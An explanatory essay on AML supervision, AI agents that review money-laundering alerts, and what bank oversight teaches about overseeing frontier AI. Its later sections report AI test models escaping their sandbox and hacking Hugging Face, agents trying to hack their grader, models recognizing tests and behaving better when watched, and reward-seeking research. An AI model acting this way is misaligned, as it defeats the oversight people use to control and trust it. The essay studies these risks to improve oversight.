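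The fear of weaker supervision is harder to assess because the new standard is not yet in force. *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's version would also emphasize systemic flaws over isolated ones. In October 2026, while the proposal was pending, Bank of America received a $1.2 billion fine for failures in its controls on illicit finance, according to *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine* (Meizlish, 2026), written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The fine shows that enforcement continued, but not what supervisors will be able to do under the new rule.

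An international evaluation of the United States does not answer the question either, because FATF (2026), the global standard-setter, assessed how effective the country's measures were as of a visit in March 2026, a month before the proposal. It found the financial system mature and highly capable but criticized gaps in corporate transparency and in the regulation of professionals outside finance, according to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026). In August, FinCEN had ended the requirement for US companies to report their owners to it, as Morrison Foerster notes. Banks need to know who their customers are to monitor them, so giving banks more flexibility does not make up for poor information about who owns a company.

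If US banks respond to supervisory pressure as Italian banks did to inspections, fewer interventions could mean fewer useful reports. Under Előd Takáts's model, fewer interventions could instead mean more useful reports from banks so frightened that they already report almost everything. US banks probably include both kinds, so a single prediction for all of them would be unreliable.

FinCEN could test whether banks catch less laundering under the rule, because the rule would take effect 12 months after it became final, which leaves time for a baseline measurement. It could write 400 simulated laundering cases, run a random half through the systems of about 20 volunteer banks before the rule took effect, and run the other half two years later. If the banks caught a much smaller share the second time, supervisors would have a reason to return to a lower threshold for action. Volunteers may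 be better than average at monitoring, so the test would measure the change at these banks and not the detection rate across the industry.

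## Language models that investigate alerts

Simulated cases can show whether a bank's software flags the right customers, but someone still has to investigate the alerts. At bunq and NatWest, staff dismissed or ignored alerts about customers who later proved to be serious problems. Some firms now give part of this work to language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to write replies. A language model that can also use other software, called an agent, can look up a customer's payments, read the results and decide what to look up next.

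### An argument instead of a score

Suppose a rule flags the furniture importer's four cash deposits. An agent opens the customer file, retrieves a year of payments, looks up the foreign company and searches the news. It then writes that the importer advertised a clearance sale that week, that the wire paid a supplier's invoice, and that the bank can close the alert. If it finds no innocent explanation, it drafts a suspicious activity report instead.

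Two of the usual checks do not fit the paragraph an agent writes about an alert. In the first, a validator lowers a cash threshold, for example from $30,000 to $25,000, and reviews the extra alerts, but the agent's paragraph has no threshold to lower. The bank could also ask the agent for a probability, but that number means little until the bank has compared many such numbers with known cases. The second check uses Shapley values, which divide a score among a fixed list of facts, whereas an agent chooses which records to read and may choose different ones for each alert.

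The agent also writes its own explanation, which may not reflect how it reached its conclusion. It could write a convincing paragraph about the clearance sale even if the sale had no effect on the decision.

A bank can test this by removing the advertisement from a copy of the file and running the agent 50 times on each version. If the agent closes the alert 45 times with the advertisement and 44 times without it, the stated reason made hardly any difference. If it closes the alert only 12 times without the advertisement, the reason mattered. The bank could also change only the customer's surname to check for the kind of discrimination found at ING. It would have to repeat these tests on many files, since results for one importer are weak evidence about other customers.

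The repeated runs are necessary because an agent can give different answers to the same question. Taktile (2026), a software vendor, had an agent search for news linking 47 real businesses to crime, and found that identical runs were 83% consistent. Senior analysts disagreed with each other about as often. But a bank can ask an analyst what she was thinking, and it can rerun an ordinary scoring model and get the same score. Even if the bank saves every record and step of an agent's work, a rerun could reach a different conclusion.

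An agent can also find the right evidence and then leave it out of its answer. *AMLBench* (2026), a test in which agents trace stolen cryptocurrency, therefore measures separately how many relevant transfers an agent retrieves and how many it includes in its final answer. The largest case, involving the exchange Bybit, has about 2.62 million transfer records, far too many for a model to read at once. When the model's input reaches 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the system condenses it. If an important transfer is lost in condensing, someone who reads only the agent's conclusion will not notice.

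### Fourteen models and 79 alerts

In early December 2026, Bretton AI, which sells AI compliance services to banks, released L1 AML Bench. "L1" refers to first-level investigations, in which an analyst closes an alert or escalates it to a more senior investigator. The benchmark tested 14 models on 79 cases. To pass a case, a model had to make the correct escalation decision and produce an accurate record that the bank could defend.

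In *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026), the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of its investigations. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 40%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 34% and 33%, respectively. With only 79 cases, the margin of error on the top score could be as much as 11 percentage points, so the order of these five models is uncertain.

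Randall's conclusion that AI "catches less than half" treats a pass rate as a detection rate. Across all the models, 65% of decisions matched those of human analysts, and 28% of attempts also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. More than half of the correct decisions therefore had inadequate reasoning or documentation. Still, 65% is not impressive for a choice between closing and escalating an alert, since random guessing would be right half the time.

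For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of wrong decisions came from mistakes in weighing the evidence, and the rest from mistakes about the data. Bank staff who check the agent's work can quickly confirm that a payment it mentions exists, but that check would miss most of the bad decisions. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in AML work increasingly depends on recognizing when not to trust machine output. To do that here, a reviewer has to weigh the evidence again, which takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

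Models did worst on complex cases. Where the customer had dealt with ten or more other parties, the average pass rate was 13%. All 14 models failed the same 24 of the 79 cases, so even a bank that picked the best model for each alert would have passed no more than 55, or 70%. Some of the reference answers for those 24 cases may have been wrong, so they are worth checking. If they were right, asking a second model would not help with these cases.

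Eight of the models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless activity, which is the opposite of defensive reporting. This could be because the models are lenient or because most alerts in the set of cases deserved escalation.

To see what such errors might cost, take the bank with 20,780 alerts, 800 of them about launderers. Suppose an agent makes the right decision for 65% of the launderers and 65% of the innocent customers, and the bank closes whatever the agent does not escalate. The earlier model that ranked alerts by probability is the comparison:

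| | Alerts left for people | Launderers among them | Launderers in closed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking model closes the lowest 60% | 8,312 | 760 | 40 |
| Agent with 65% accuracy | 7,513 | 520 | 280 |

The agent saves slightly more work but misses seven times as many launderers. Real alerts may be easier than the benchmark's cases, so this comparison is not a forecast of how an agent would perform at a bank. But it does show that an agent has to be much better than 65% to compete with a fairly simple statistical model.

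The bank could detect an agent this poor by sampling the alerts it closed. A random 500 would include about ten launderers, compared with one or two in a sample of the same size from the ranking model's closed alerts. Reviewers should read the customer's file before the agent's argument for closing the alert. In the retail fraud experiment, explanations mainly made analysts more confident, and an agent's prose is likely to be more persuasive than a list of factors.

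### How people score, and what users report

Randall gives no pass rate for human analysts under the same grading, so the 43% is hard to interpret. The models' decisions were compared with analysts' decisions, but analysts also disagree with each other. A fair comparison would give the same 79 cases to a second group of analysts and grade their records by the same standard. Many busy first-level analysts would probably fail on documentation too, judging by bunq's files.

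Taktile compared its agents with human analysts at searching the news about 47 businesses, which experts had labeled in nine categories of bad news. The agents' evidence scored an average of 14.60 out of 20, against 13.50 for the analysts, and the agents did better on all four measures, including judging the level of risk. But searching the news is only one step in an investigation, and it suits software that reads quickly. The two tests are compatible if agents are already good at collecting evidence but still unreliable at interpreting patterns of payments.

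Results from daily use come from vendors, and no bank appears to have published error rates for agents working on its own alerts. Bretton AI says that Meso, a company that converts ordinary money into cryptocurrency and back, cut the time it spent on alerts by 90% and can now handle ten times as many. It also says Meso's staff deal with 95% fewer false positives. None of these figures shows how many suspicious customers the agents cleared, a question HSBC and Google also left open about their scoring system.

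Low scores on Bretton AI's benchmark could hurt its business by discouraging banks from using AI, but they could also help it by persuading a bank to buy a specialist's product instead of using a general model directly. The company divides the work roughly where the benchmark results would suggest. When it launched a product for complex cases, Bretton AI (2026) described first-level reviews as high-volume and repetitive, and said that escalated investigations needed an experienced person's judgment. Bretton AI's *AI-native managed services for AML* also describes teams of roughly ten analysts whom the company employs to handle clients' alerts and investigations.

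### A footnote and a framework

The US model guidance of April 2026 excludes generative AI (which produces text or other content) and agentic AI, though it covers other AI models. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies call the excluded types "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave a bank's own risk management to determine the right controls. A bank could therefore have several pages of advice on how to validate a learned model that raises an alert, but only one sentence about the agent that closes it.

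In American Banker, the opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the exclusion for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. Another opinion article there, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, suggests that the agencies left it out because any fixed framework would soon be out of date, not because banks could leave it ungoverned. The second reading fits the footnote better. The exclusion matters less than it seems, because the guidance is not binding and banks must still have their AML programs tested independently, but it does leave banks without a common idea of what a good test of an agent would look like.

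The agencies planned to request information on how banks manage the risks of AI, including generative and agentic systems, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. They do not appear to have published the request by early December. Such a request imposes no rules (The Daily Record, 2026) but helps agencies decide whether to act. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, five agencies made a broader request about AI, described in CFPB's *Agencies seek wide range of views on financial institutions' use*.

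Other supervisors moved first. In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. By October, banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six unnamed sources (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

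On November 4 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, so it covers much of what the April guidance left out. The OCC says it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed it.

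Examiners may judge a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. The principle is sensible, but drafting is riskier in AML than the example implies. If a draft leaves out the importer's foreign wire, the person who approves it may close the alert without ever seeing the wire.

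The framework distinguishes between a person who approves each output before the bank uses it and a person who monitors the system and can step in, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Monitoring works when failures are visible. Someone complains if an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, but no one complains if it wrongly clears a launderer. A bank that relies on monitoring therefore needs its own way to detect such errors, such as adding simulated laundering cases to the agent's queue.

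Morrison Foerster also stresses that the framework sets no enforceable standards, and its advice on what a bank "may" document or test leaves much to the bank's discretion. The European Union's AML Regulation will be binding, but it requires human intervention only for certain decisions. Closing a single alert is not one of them, so an agent could probably do it alone. Singapore's proposed guidelines address the problem more directly, because they would impose stricter controls on a system the more a bank relies on it.

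None of these documents discusses how agents affect the value of written records as evidence. DNB could fine bunq partly because the files contained nothing on 73 flagged payments. An agent would have produced a well-written explanation for each one, whether or not it made sense. Examiners who used to look for missing explanations will have to check whether the explanations are true.

### When a report costs almost nothing

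Agents also reduce the cost of writing suspicious activity reports, which in Takáts's model encourages banks to report too much. An example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the bank's 20,780 alerts fall into three groups, and each launderer it fails to report costs it $5,000 on average, an average that includes the many who are never discovered.

| Alerts | Number | Launderers | Expected cost of not reporting one alert |
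|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1,500 | 600 | $2,000 |
| Doubtful | 5,000 | 150 | $150 |
| Weak | 14,280 | 50 | $18 |

If filing a report costs a bank $180 more than closing the alert, the bank reports only the strong cases. If an agent cuts the difference to $50, the bank also reports the doubtful ones, for a total of 6,500 reports. At $5, it reports every alert and files almost 14 times as many reports as it did at $180. The 14,280 reports added between $50 and $5 cover only 50 more launderers.

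The opposing argument is that an agent can also investigate more thoroughly. An analyst with 20 minutes may report a doubtful case because she has no time to resolve it, while an agent can look up every supplier. Suppose this extra work separates the 5,000 doubtful alerts into 500 that include 130 launderers and 4,500 that include 20. If filing a report costs $50 more than closing an alert, the bank now files 2,000 reports instead of 6,500, covering 730 launderers instead of 750.

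But if the difference is only $5, the bank still reports everything, because leaving out one of the 4,500 carries an expected cost of about $22. Better triage helps the bank identify weak cases but doesn't give it a reason to leave them out. The bank would file only the 2,000 reports if each report carried a $25 fee, or if the expected cost of a missed launderer fell from $5,000 to $1,000. The agencies' assurance that short notes on closed cases are enough and FinCEN's proposal to reserve major action for serious failures both move toward giving banks a reason to leave out weak cases.

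The figures are invented, and the argument for triage assumes that agents judge doubtful cases well, which is where they did worst on the December benchmark. There seem to be no public data yet on whether firms that use agents file more or fewer reports. FinCEN could collect these data by adding a box to the report form for banks to mark when software wrote the first draft. Investigators might also want the box, because a hesitant or detailed account by an analyst can hint at how strong the suspicion was, and that hint is lost if an agent writes up weak cases as fluently as strong ones.

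## Which lessons apply to the oversight of more capable AI

The companies that build the language models banks now use face a problem similar to detecting money laundering. They must look for dangerous behavior that is rare, that a person or a model may be hiding, and that often leaves no victim to complain.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. As a precedent, he cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

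Other writers had borrowed from finance earlier. Jonas Schuett suggested that AI companies adopt the "three lines of defense" common in banks, in which managers own their risks, a separate risk team challenges them, and internal auditors check both. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that firms renting out computing power should check who their largest customers are, as banks do. But a customer could split a large job among several providers to stay under a computing threshold, much as the furniture importer may have split its deposits to avoid cash reporting.

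These proposals borrow ways of organizing oversight. The more detailed parallels below are mostly inferred from the AML record, and nobody appears to have tested them at an AI company.

### A hack that nobody had to report

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). California already had a law on AI incidents, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), but the state said the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public learned about the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose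 it.

SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, according to the legal text on CounselStack. Large developers must also send the office an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

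The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

| | US suspicious activity report | SB 53 incident report | EU code of practice |
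|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reason to suspect a crime | A critical safety incident | A serious incident |
| Usual deadline | 30 days | 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | FinCEN | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office |

What triggers a report matters more than the deadline for filing it. A US bank must report a $5,000 transaction if it has reason to suspect money laundering, and FinCEN received 4.8 million reports in a year under this low threshold. California's SB 53 sets a higher one. It lists four kinds of incident, two of which count only if someone is killed or injured, so the state had no right to a report about models that had broken out of a test and attacked another company. The European code might have covered the attack as a cybersecurity breach, if regulators applied it to models still in testing.

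OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. The amendment would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", it would also cover some near misses. Including them improves the law, because whether an escaped model hurts anyone depends partly on luck, and the developer has the same weakness to fix either way.

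### Whether fines for silence would produce too many reports

In Előd Takáts's model, banks report too much when fines for failing to report are high, banks pay nothing for needless reports, and the authorities can't tell strong suspicions from weak ones. SB 53 meets the first condition only weakly, since it limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation. It meets the second because developers pay nothing for reporting a harmless incident.

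The third condition does not hold yet, because so few companies build frontier models. If a broader law led 20 developers to report one near miss each a week, California would receive 1,040 reports a year. One full-time employee could read them all, at two hours per report. For now, the state is much more likely to receive too few reports than too many.

That could change if developers let software decide what to report. AI companies use automated monitors to watch their agents, and a monitor can raise alerts much faster than people can investigate them. If each of the 20 developers forwarded 50 unresolved alerts a day, the state would receive 365,000 a year and need about 350 people to read them. A higher fine for missing an incident would then encourage developers to forward even more.

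*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lists the triage of incident information among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks. It also says the state should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. California can do both by asking for each incident's severity on the reporting form and never fining a company merely because its report turned out to be trivial. The form should also separate AI escapes from minor software faults, so that important reports are not lost among many small ones.

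Feedback to developers on their reports would help too. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries of incidents every year, according to Fisher Phillips. A developer will be able to learn from these about other companies' failures, but not whether its own reports were useful. FinCEN can't answer each of the millions of reports it receives, but California could easily answer a few hundred. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), so officials could discuss the details with the developer without publishing them.

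New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute compares in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If each state defined an incident differently, a cautious company might report everything to all of them. A common form would prevent some of that duplication.

### When an AI company should call the police

Defensive reporting is a more immediate danger when companies report their users. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous year without telling the police. It had judged that the account did not meet its standard for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. After the shooting, OpenAI widened its criteria to include some users who do not mention a target, method or time.

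The decision resembles a bank's choice of alert threshold. In an invented example, a company has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. Its software flags 80 of those 100 and one in 10,000 of the other users.

| Whom the company refers | Users referred | Planning violence | Innocent users per planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those making explicit, imminent threats | 150 | 30 | 4 |
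| Also those with no stated target or date | 3,000 | 60 | 49 |
| Everyone the software flags | 10,080 | 80 | 125 |

Moving from the first row to the second identifies 30 more people planning violence, one for every 95 extra referrals. That would be a poor yield for a bank looking for money laundering, but stopping one killing may be worth 95 police inquiries. Referring everyone would identify only 20 more, one for every 354 extra referrals. Many of the innocent users referred would be writing fiction or describing thoughts they would never act on, and some might stop asking for help if they expected the police to read their conversations.

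An AI company choosing among these rows has an even more one-sided incentive than a bank. The public usually never learns about a launderer the bank missed, but it would learn about a killer the company missed. Needless police visits rarely make the news. AI companies might therefore refer too many users even without a legal penalty for failing to report. If a government also fined them for each missed attacker and no one counted the needless referrals, they would have good reason to move toward the last row.

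It is easier to get feedback about violence than about laundering. Police who visit a user referred by an AI company can often tell within days whether there was a weapon or a plan. If they told the company what they found, it could compare how many useful referrals came from explicit threats and how many from vaguer ones. Companies could also publish how many users they refer and how many of those the police consider a genuine risk.

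A central office could filter referrals before local police receive them, somewhat as a financial intelligence unit does with banks' reports. Its staff could notice that two companies had reported the same person, which neither company would know. But the office would have to work much faster than most financial intelligence units, because someone may act on a threat within hours.

### Whether an embedded evaluator is like a bank examiner

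In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of progress across the industry. The first three have close counterparts in bank supervision. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or organizations they license would test for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" would check how companies manage those risks (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

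Anthropic voluntarily began the third measure in October by giving this kind of access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing resident examiners in the largest banks.

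The 2011 US model guidance expected critics of a model to have incentives, competence and influence. METR is strong on competence, where many AML validators were weak, but its influence is more doubtful.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it accepts free use of the companies' models. Gyges also traces indirect links between METR's funding and investors in Anthropic. METR has only about 35 employees, too few to watch a company of thousands. Gyges gives the least weight to Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement at any time.

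That last objection deserves more weight than Gyges gives it, because a bank can't remove an examiner for being difficult. The objection about money is weaker than it looks, because the OCC is funded largely by fees from the banks it supervises. The law protects its examiners by making the banks pay and giving them little say over who examines them. Gyges also exaggerates how rarely industries outside entertainment regulate themselves. US securities brokers have an industry-run regulator, the one that questioned UBS about its faulty spreadsheet. But federal law backs that regulator, and brokers can't simply opt out.

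METR's record gives some reason to trust its independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. The colleague who signed U.S. Bank's validation report without validating anything raised no such objection. Still, no regulator backed METR's disagreement, and METR published it on November 5, 16 weeks after the date it concerned.

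Secrecy also weakens METR more than it would weaken a bank examiner, because METR's main power is to publish and each important redaction reduces its influence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for a related report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still share its main conclusions freely and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings secret, but they can order a bank to fix a problem without first persuading the public.

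The terms Anthropic announced in October give it no veto over publication and let it demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. The terms of the November assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The October terms are better. A government examiner could go further by seeing everything and passing the sensitive parts to officials with the power to act.

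Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture, another of its evaluators, raises the same questions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Yet Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it may not want to alarm its customers. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

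A company that volunteers for oversight can decide how much of it to accept. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all, pointing out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei's November essay partly answers this by calling for binding rules and warning against trusting self-regulation "as a complete solution." The AML cases support that warning. U.S. Bank's managers canceled a test because it found too many missed cases, and an AI company under commercial pressure could do the same unless someone outside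 the company can require the test.

### Checking coverage and planting failures

At TD Bank, examiners could have found the largest gap by asking which payments the software monitored, without knowing how it scored them. The equivalent first step at an AI company would be to list every place where its models run, including training and internal tests, and check whether anyone monitors each one.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason to start there. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also notes that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere it uses a model. Apollo benefits from this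 argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the July hack did involve models that OpenAI was still testing.

An evaluator could then test the monitor with planted failures, as a bank can add simulated launderers to its data. Suppose a company runs agents in 12 kinds of environment. The evaluator inserts ten harmless violations into each, such as an attempt to contact a decoy website, and the monitor detects 108 of the 120. If ten of the 12 misses came from the environment where the company trains new models, the monitor missed every violation there, despite an overall detection rate of 90%. The company would have a problem like the one at UBS, where many wire transfers never reached the new monitoring system.

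*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a similar proposal for security. Amodei suggests that auditors use simulated cyberattacks to test how well companies protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. This is one of his most practical ideas because the auditors know exactly which attacks they made. They should also test what happens after an alert. bunq had no record of reviewing many of the payments its software flagged, and an AI company could just as easily ignore its monitor's alerts.

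Engineers still need explanations, for example to understand why a monitor missed a planted violation. But a company can explain well how its model reasons in one environment and know nothing about what it does in another, so an evaluator with limited time should look for unmonitored environments first.

### Candor and the burden of proof

A supervisor can punish a lack of candor without measuring the underlying risk, as New York showed with Swedbank. SB 53 similarly forbids developers from lying about catastrophic risks or how they manage them.

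In the first dispute of this kind, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, including assessments of loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A court could decide whether that is true by comparing what OpenAI promised with what it published, without needing to know how dangerous the models are.

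Besides a ban on lying, regulators need the power to ask specific questions and punish incomplete answers, because a company can mislead them with true statements. TD Bank told a regulator about its rules for monitoring phone payments without mentioning that the thresholds were almost impossible to reach. An AI company could likewise describe its monitor accurately but leave out the environments it does not cover. Penalties must also be large enough to deter companies. SB 53's limit of $1 million is trivial for a company about to release a model worth billions.

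It is harder to decide who should have to prove that a model is safe. DNB lost much of its case against bunq because it could not show that the bank's method failed. A government agency that had to prove a model dangerous before blocking it would face the same difficulty.

Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that present an unacceptable risk, through a clear administrative process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would place more of the burden on developers. Deutscher reports that they wrote that passing successive capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place." This would reverse the burden of proof in the bunq case.

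Shifting the burden of proof to developers makes sense for the most dangerous capabilities, but it would delay the release of some safe AI models because nobody could prove them safe in time. Governments could limit these delays by stating in advance which tests a developer must pass, and by shifting the burden only above a high capability threshold.

### A model that can recognize a test

Bank supervision is a poor guide to overseeing models that may react to being examined. A transaction monitoring model gives a deposit the same score whether it is real or invented by an examiner, but a capable language model may detect signs of a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

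In an invented example, a model breaks its rules in 5% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, but never when it suspects one. An auditor runs 200 tests.

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Failure rate the auditor can expect | Chance of seeing no failures in 200 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 60% | 2% | 2% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 61% |

If a model's true failure rate is *m*, and it recognizes a share *d* of the tests and passes all of those, the auditor will on average measure a failure rate of *m*(1 − *d*). Running more tests makes that measurement more precise but no closer to *m* on average. A bank that samples too few closed alerts can fix the problem by sampling more, but an auditor in this position needs tests that are harder for the model to recognize.

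A model may also do what it thinks its grader rewards, even where its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) measures this by training models on invented documents meant to change their beliefs about the grader. If a model seeks reward, its behavior should change with those beliefs.

The researchers used the documents to give models conflicting beliefs, in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. Changing only the belief about the grader would have left the result ambiguous. If a model switched to a coding style it believed the grader preferred, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training, and the later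 versions sided with the grader more often.

Judging a model only by its test scores is risky, because a developer who rewards a model for passing safety tests may end up with one that is good at working out what the tests reward. Amodei's September essay describes the agents in the Hugging Face incident as having tried to hack the grader evaluating them, which no bank's monitoring model has done.

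An auditor can test whether a model's behavior changes depending on what it believes the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues did this by changing the model's beliefs about the grader, much as a bank can test its reviewers by changing the scores in old files. If the model behaves the same regardless of those beliefs, its test results are better evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The experiment requires retraining copies of the model, so an outsider who can only send questions to a finished model cannot run it. This is a strong argument for giving evaluators deep access.

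Auditors can also study records of real work, where there is no test to recognize, and plant violations that never pass through the model. In the example with 120 planted violations, the auditors are testing the company's monitor, so they can write the violations themselves. This works as long as the monitor is a simple program, but if it is another capable model, it might also recognize the test.

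Bank supervisors have dealt with managers and launderers who react to oversight, even though the banks' scoring software did not. U.S. Bank's compliance chief removed mention of the bank's alert caps from a presentation, and launderers change their methods when banks close their accounts. Examiners learned to compare what managers told them with the bank's own records. The same habit would help with AI companies, although an examiner would have to doubt the model as well as the managers.

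### Supervisors without powers

Government examiners have supervised US banks for generations. In most countries, nobody has comparable authority over AI companies. SB 53 mainly relies on developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, an approach that Singer and colleagues call "trust but verify." The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them, but the Commission has far less experience than the banking agencies.

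One reply is that legislatures can create such powers, as they once did for banks. Amodei's proposals would give the US government much of what it lacks, including the power to block a model before its developer uses it internally. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to work on AI. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

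The AML cases suggest another reply, that legal powers are less decisive than they seem. The OCC took about seven years to go from criticizing U.S. Bank's validation to issuing a formal order. TD Bank's gaps lasted more than a decade under several regulators with full access. In May 2026, US bank regulators delayed some cybersecurity examinations to give banks time to understand Anthropic's Mythos model, which is good at finding security weaknesses. Examiners also needed time to understand the technology, despite their strong legal powers, and the OCC was trying out the model itself, according to Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026).

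In one respect, time is a larger obstacle to AI oversight than the law is. A bank can run the same monitoring system for years, so an examiner who finds a fault late can still get it fixed. AI developers replace their models within months. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic now waits 14 days. METR's disagreement about the mid-July models appeared after 113 days, too late to affect a decision under either waiting period. If governments adopt a waiting period, they should make it at least as long as a proper review takes, or let evaluators start during training to finish in time.

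### When one miss is too many

A bank that stops reviewing 12,468 low-ranked alerts may miss 40 launderers and still do more good overall, if its analysts use the time to find others. This reasoning holds only if the harm from each missed case is limited. Money laundering can support terrorism and human trafficking, so the harm may be terrible, but one missed customer rarely threatens a whole country.

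The Hugging Face incident did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, catching a thousand agents that tell small lies would not make up for missing one such group.

Testing alone also cannot show that such an event is sufficiently unlikely. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one task in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 tests without a single failure. For a failure rate below one in a million, the auditor needs about three million. Even these figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not detect that it is being tested.

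The most convincing argument for reporting near misses is that disasters often have smaller precursors. Developers disclosed several breakouts in the summer of 2026, and each one gave them a chance to find a fault before a more capable model could exploit it. Supervisors can count near misses, compare them across companies and check whether developers have fixed the causes, but only if developers have to report incidents in which nobody was hurt.

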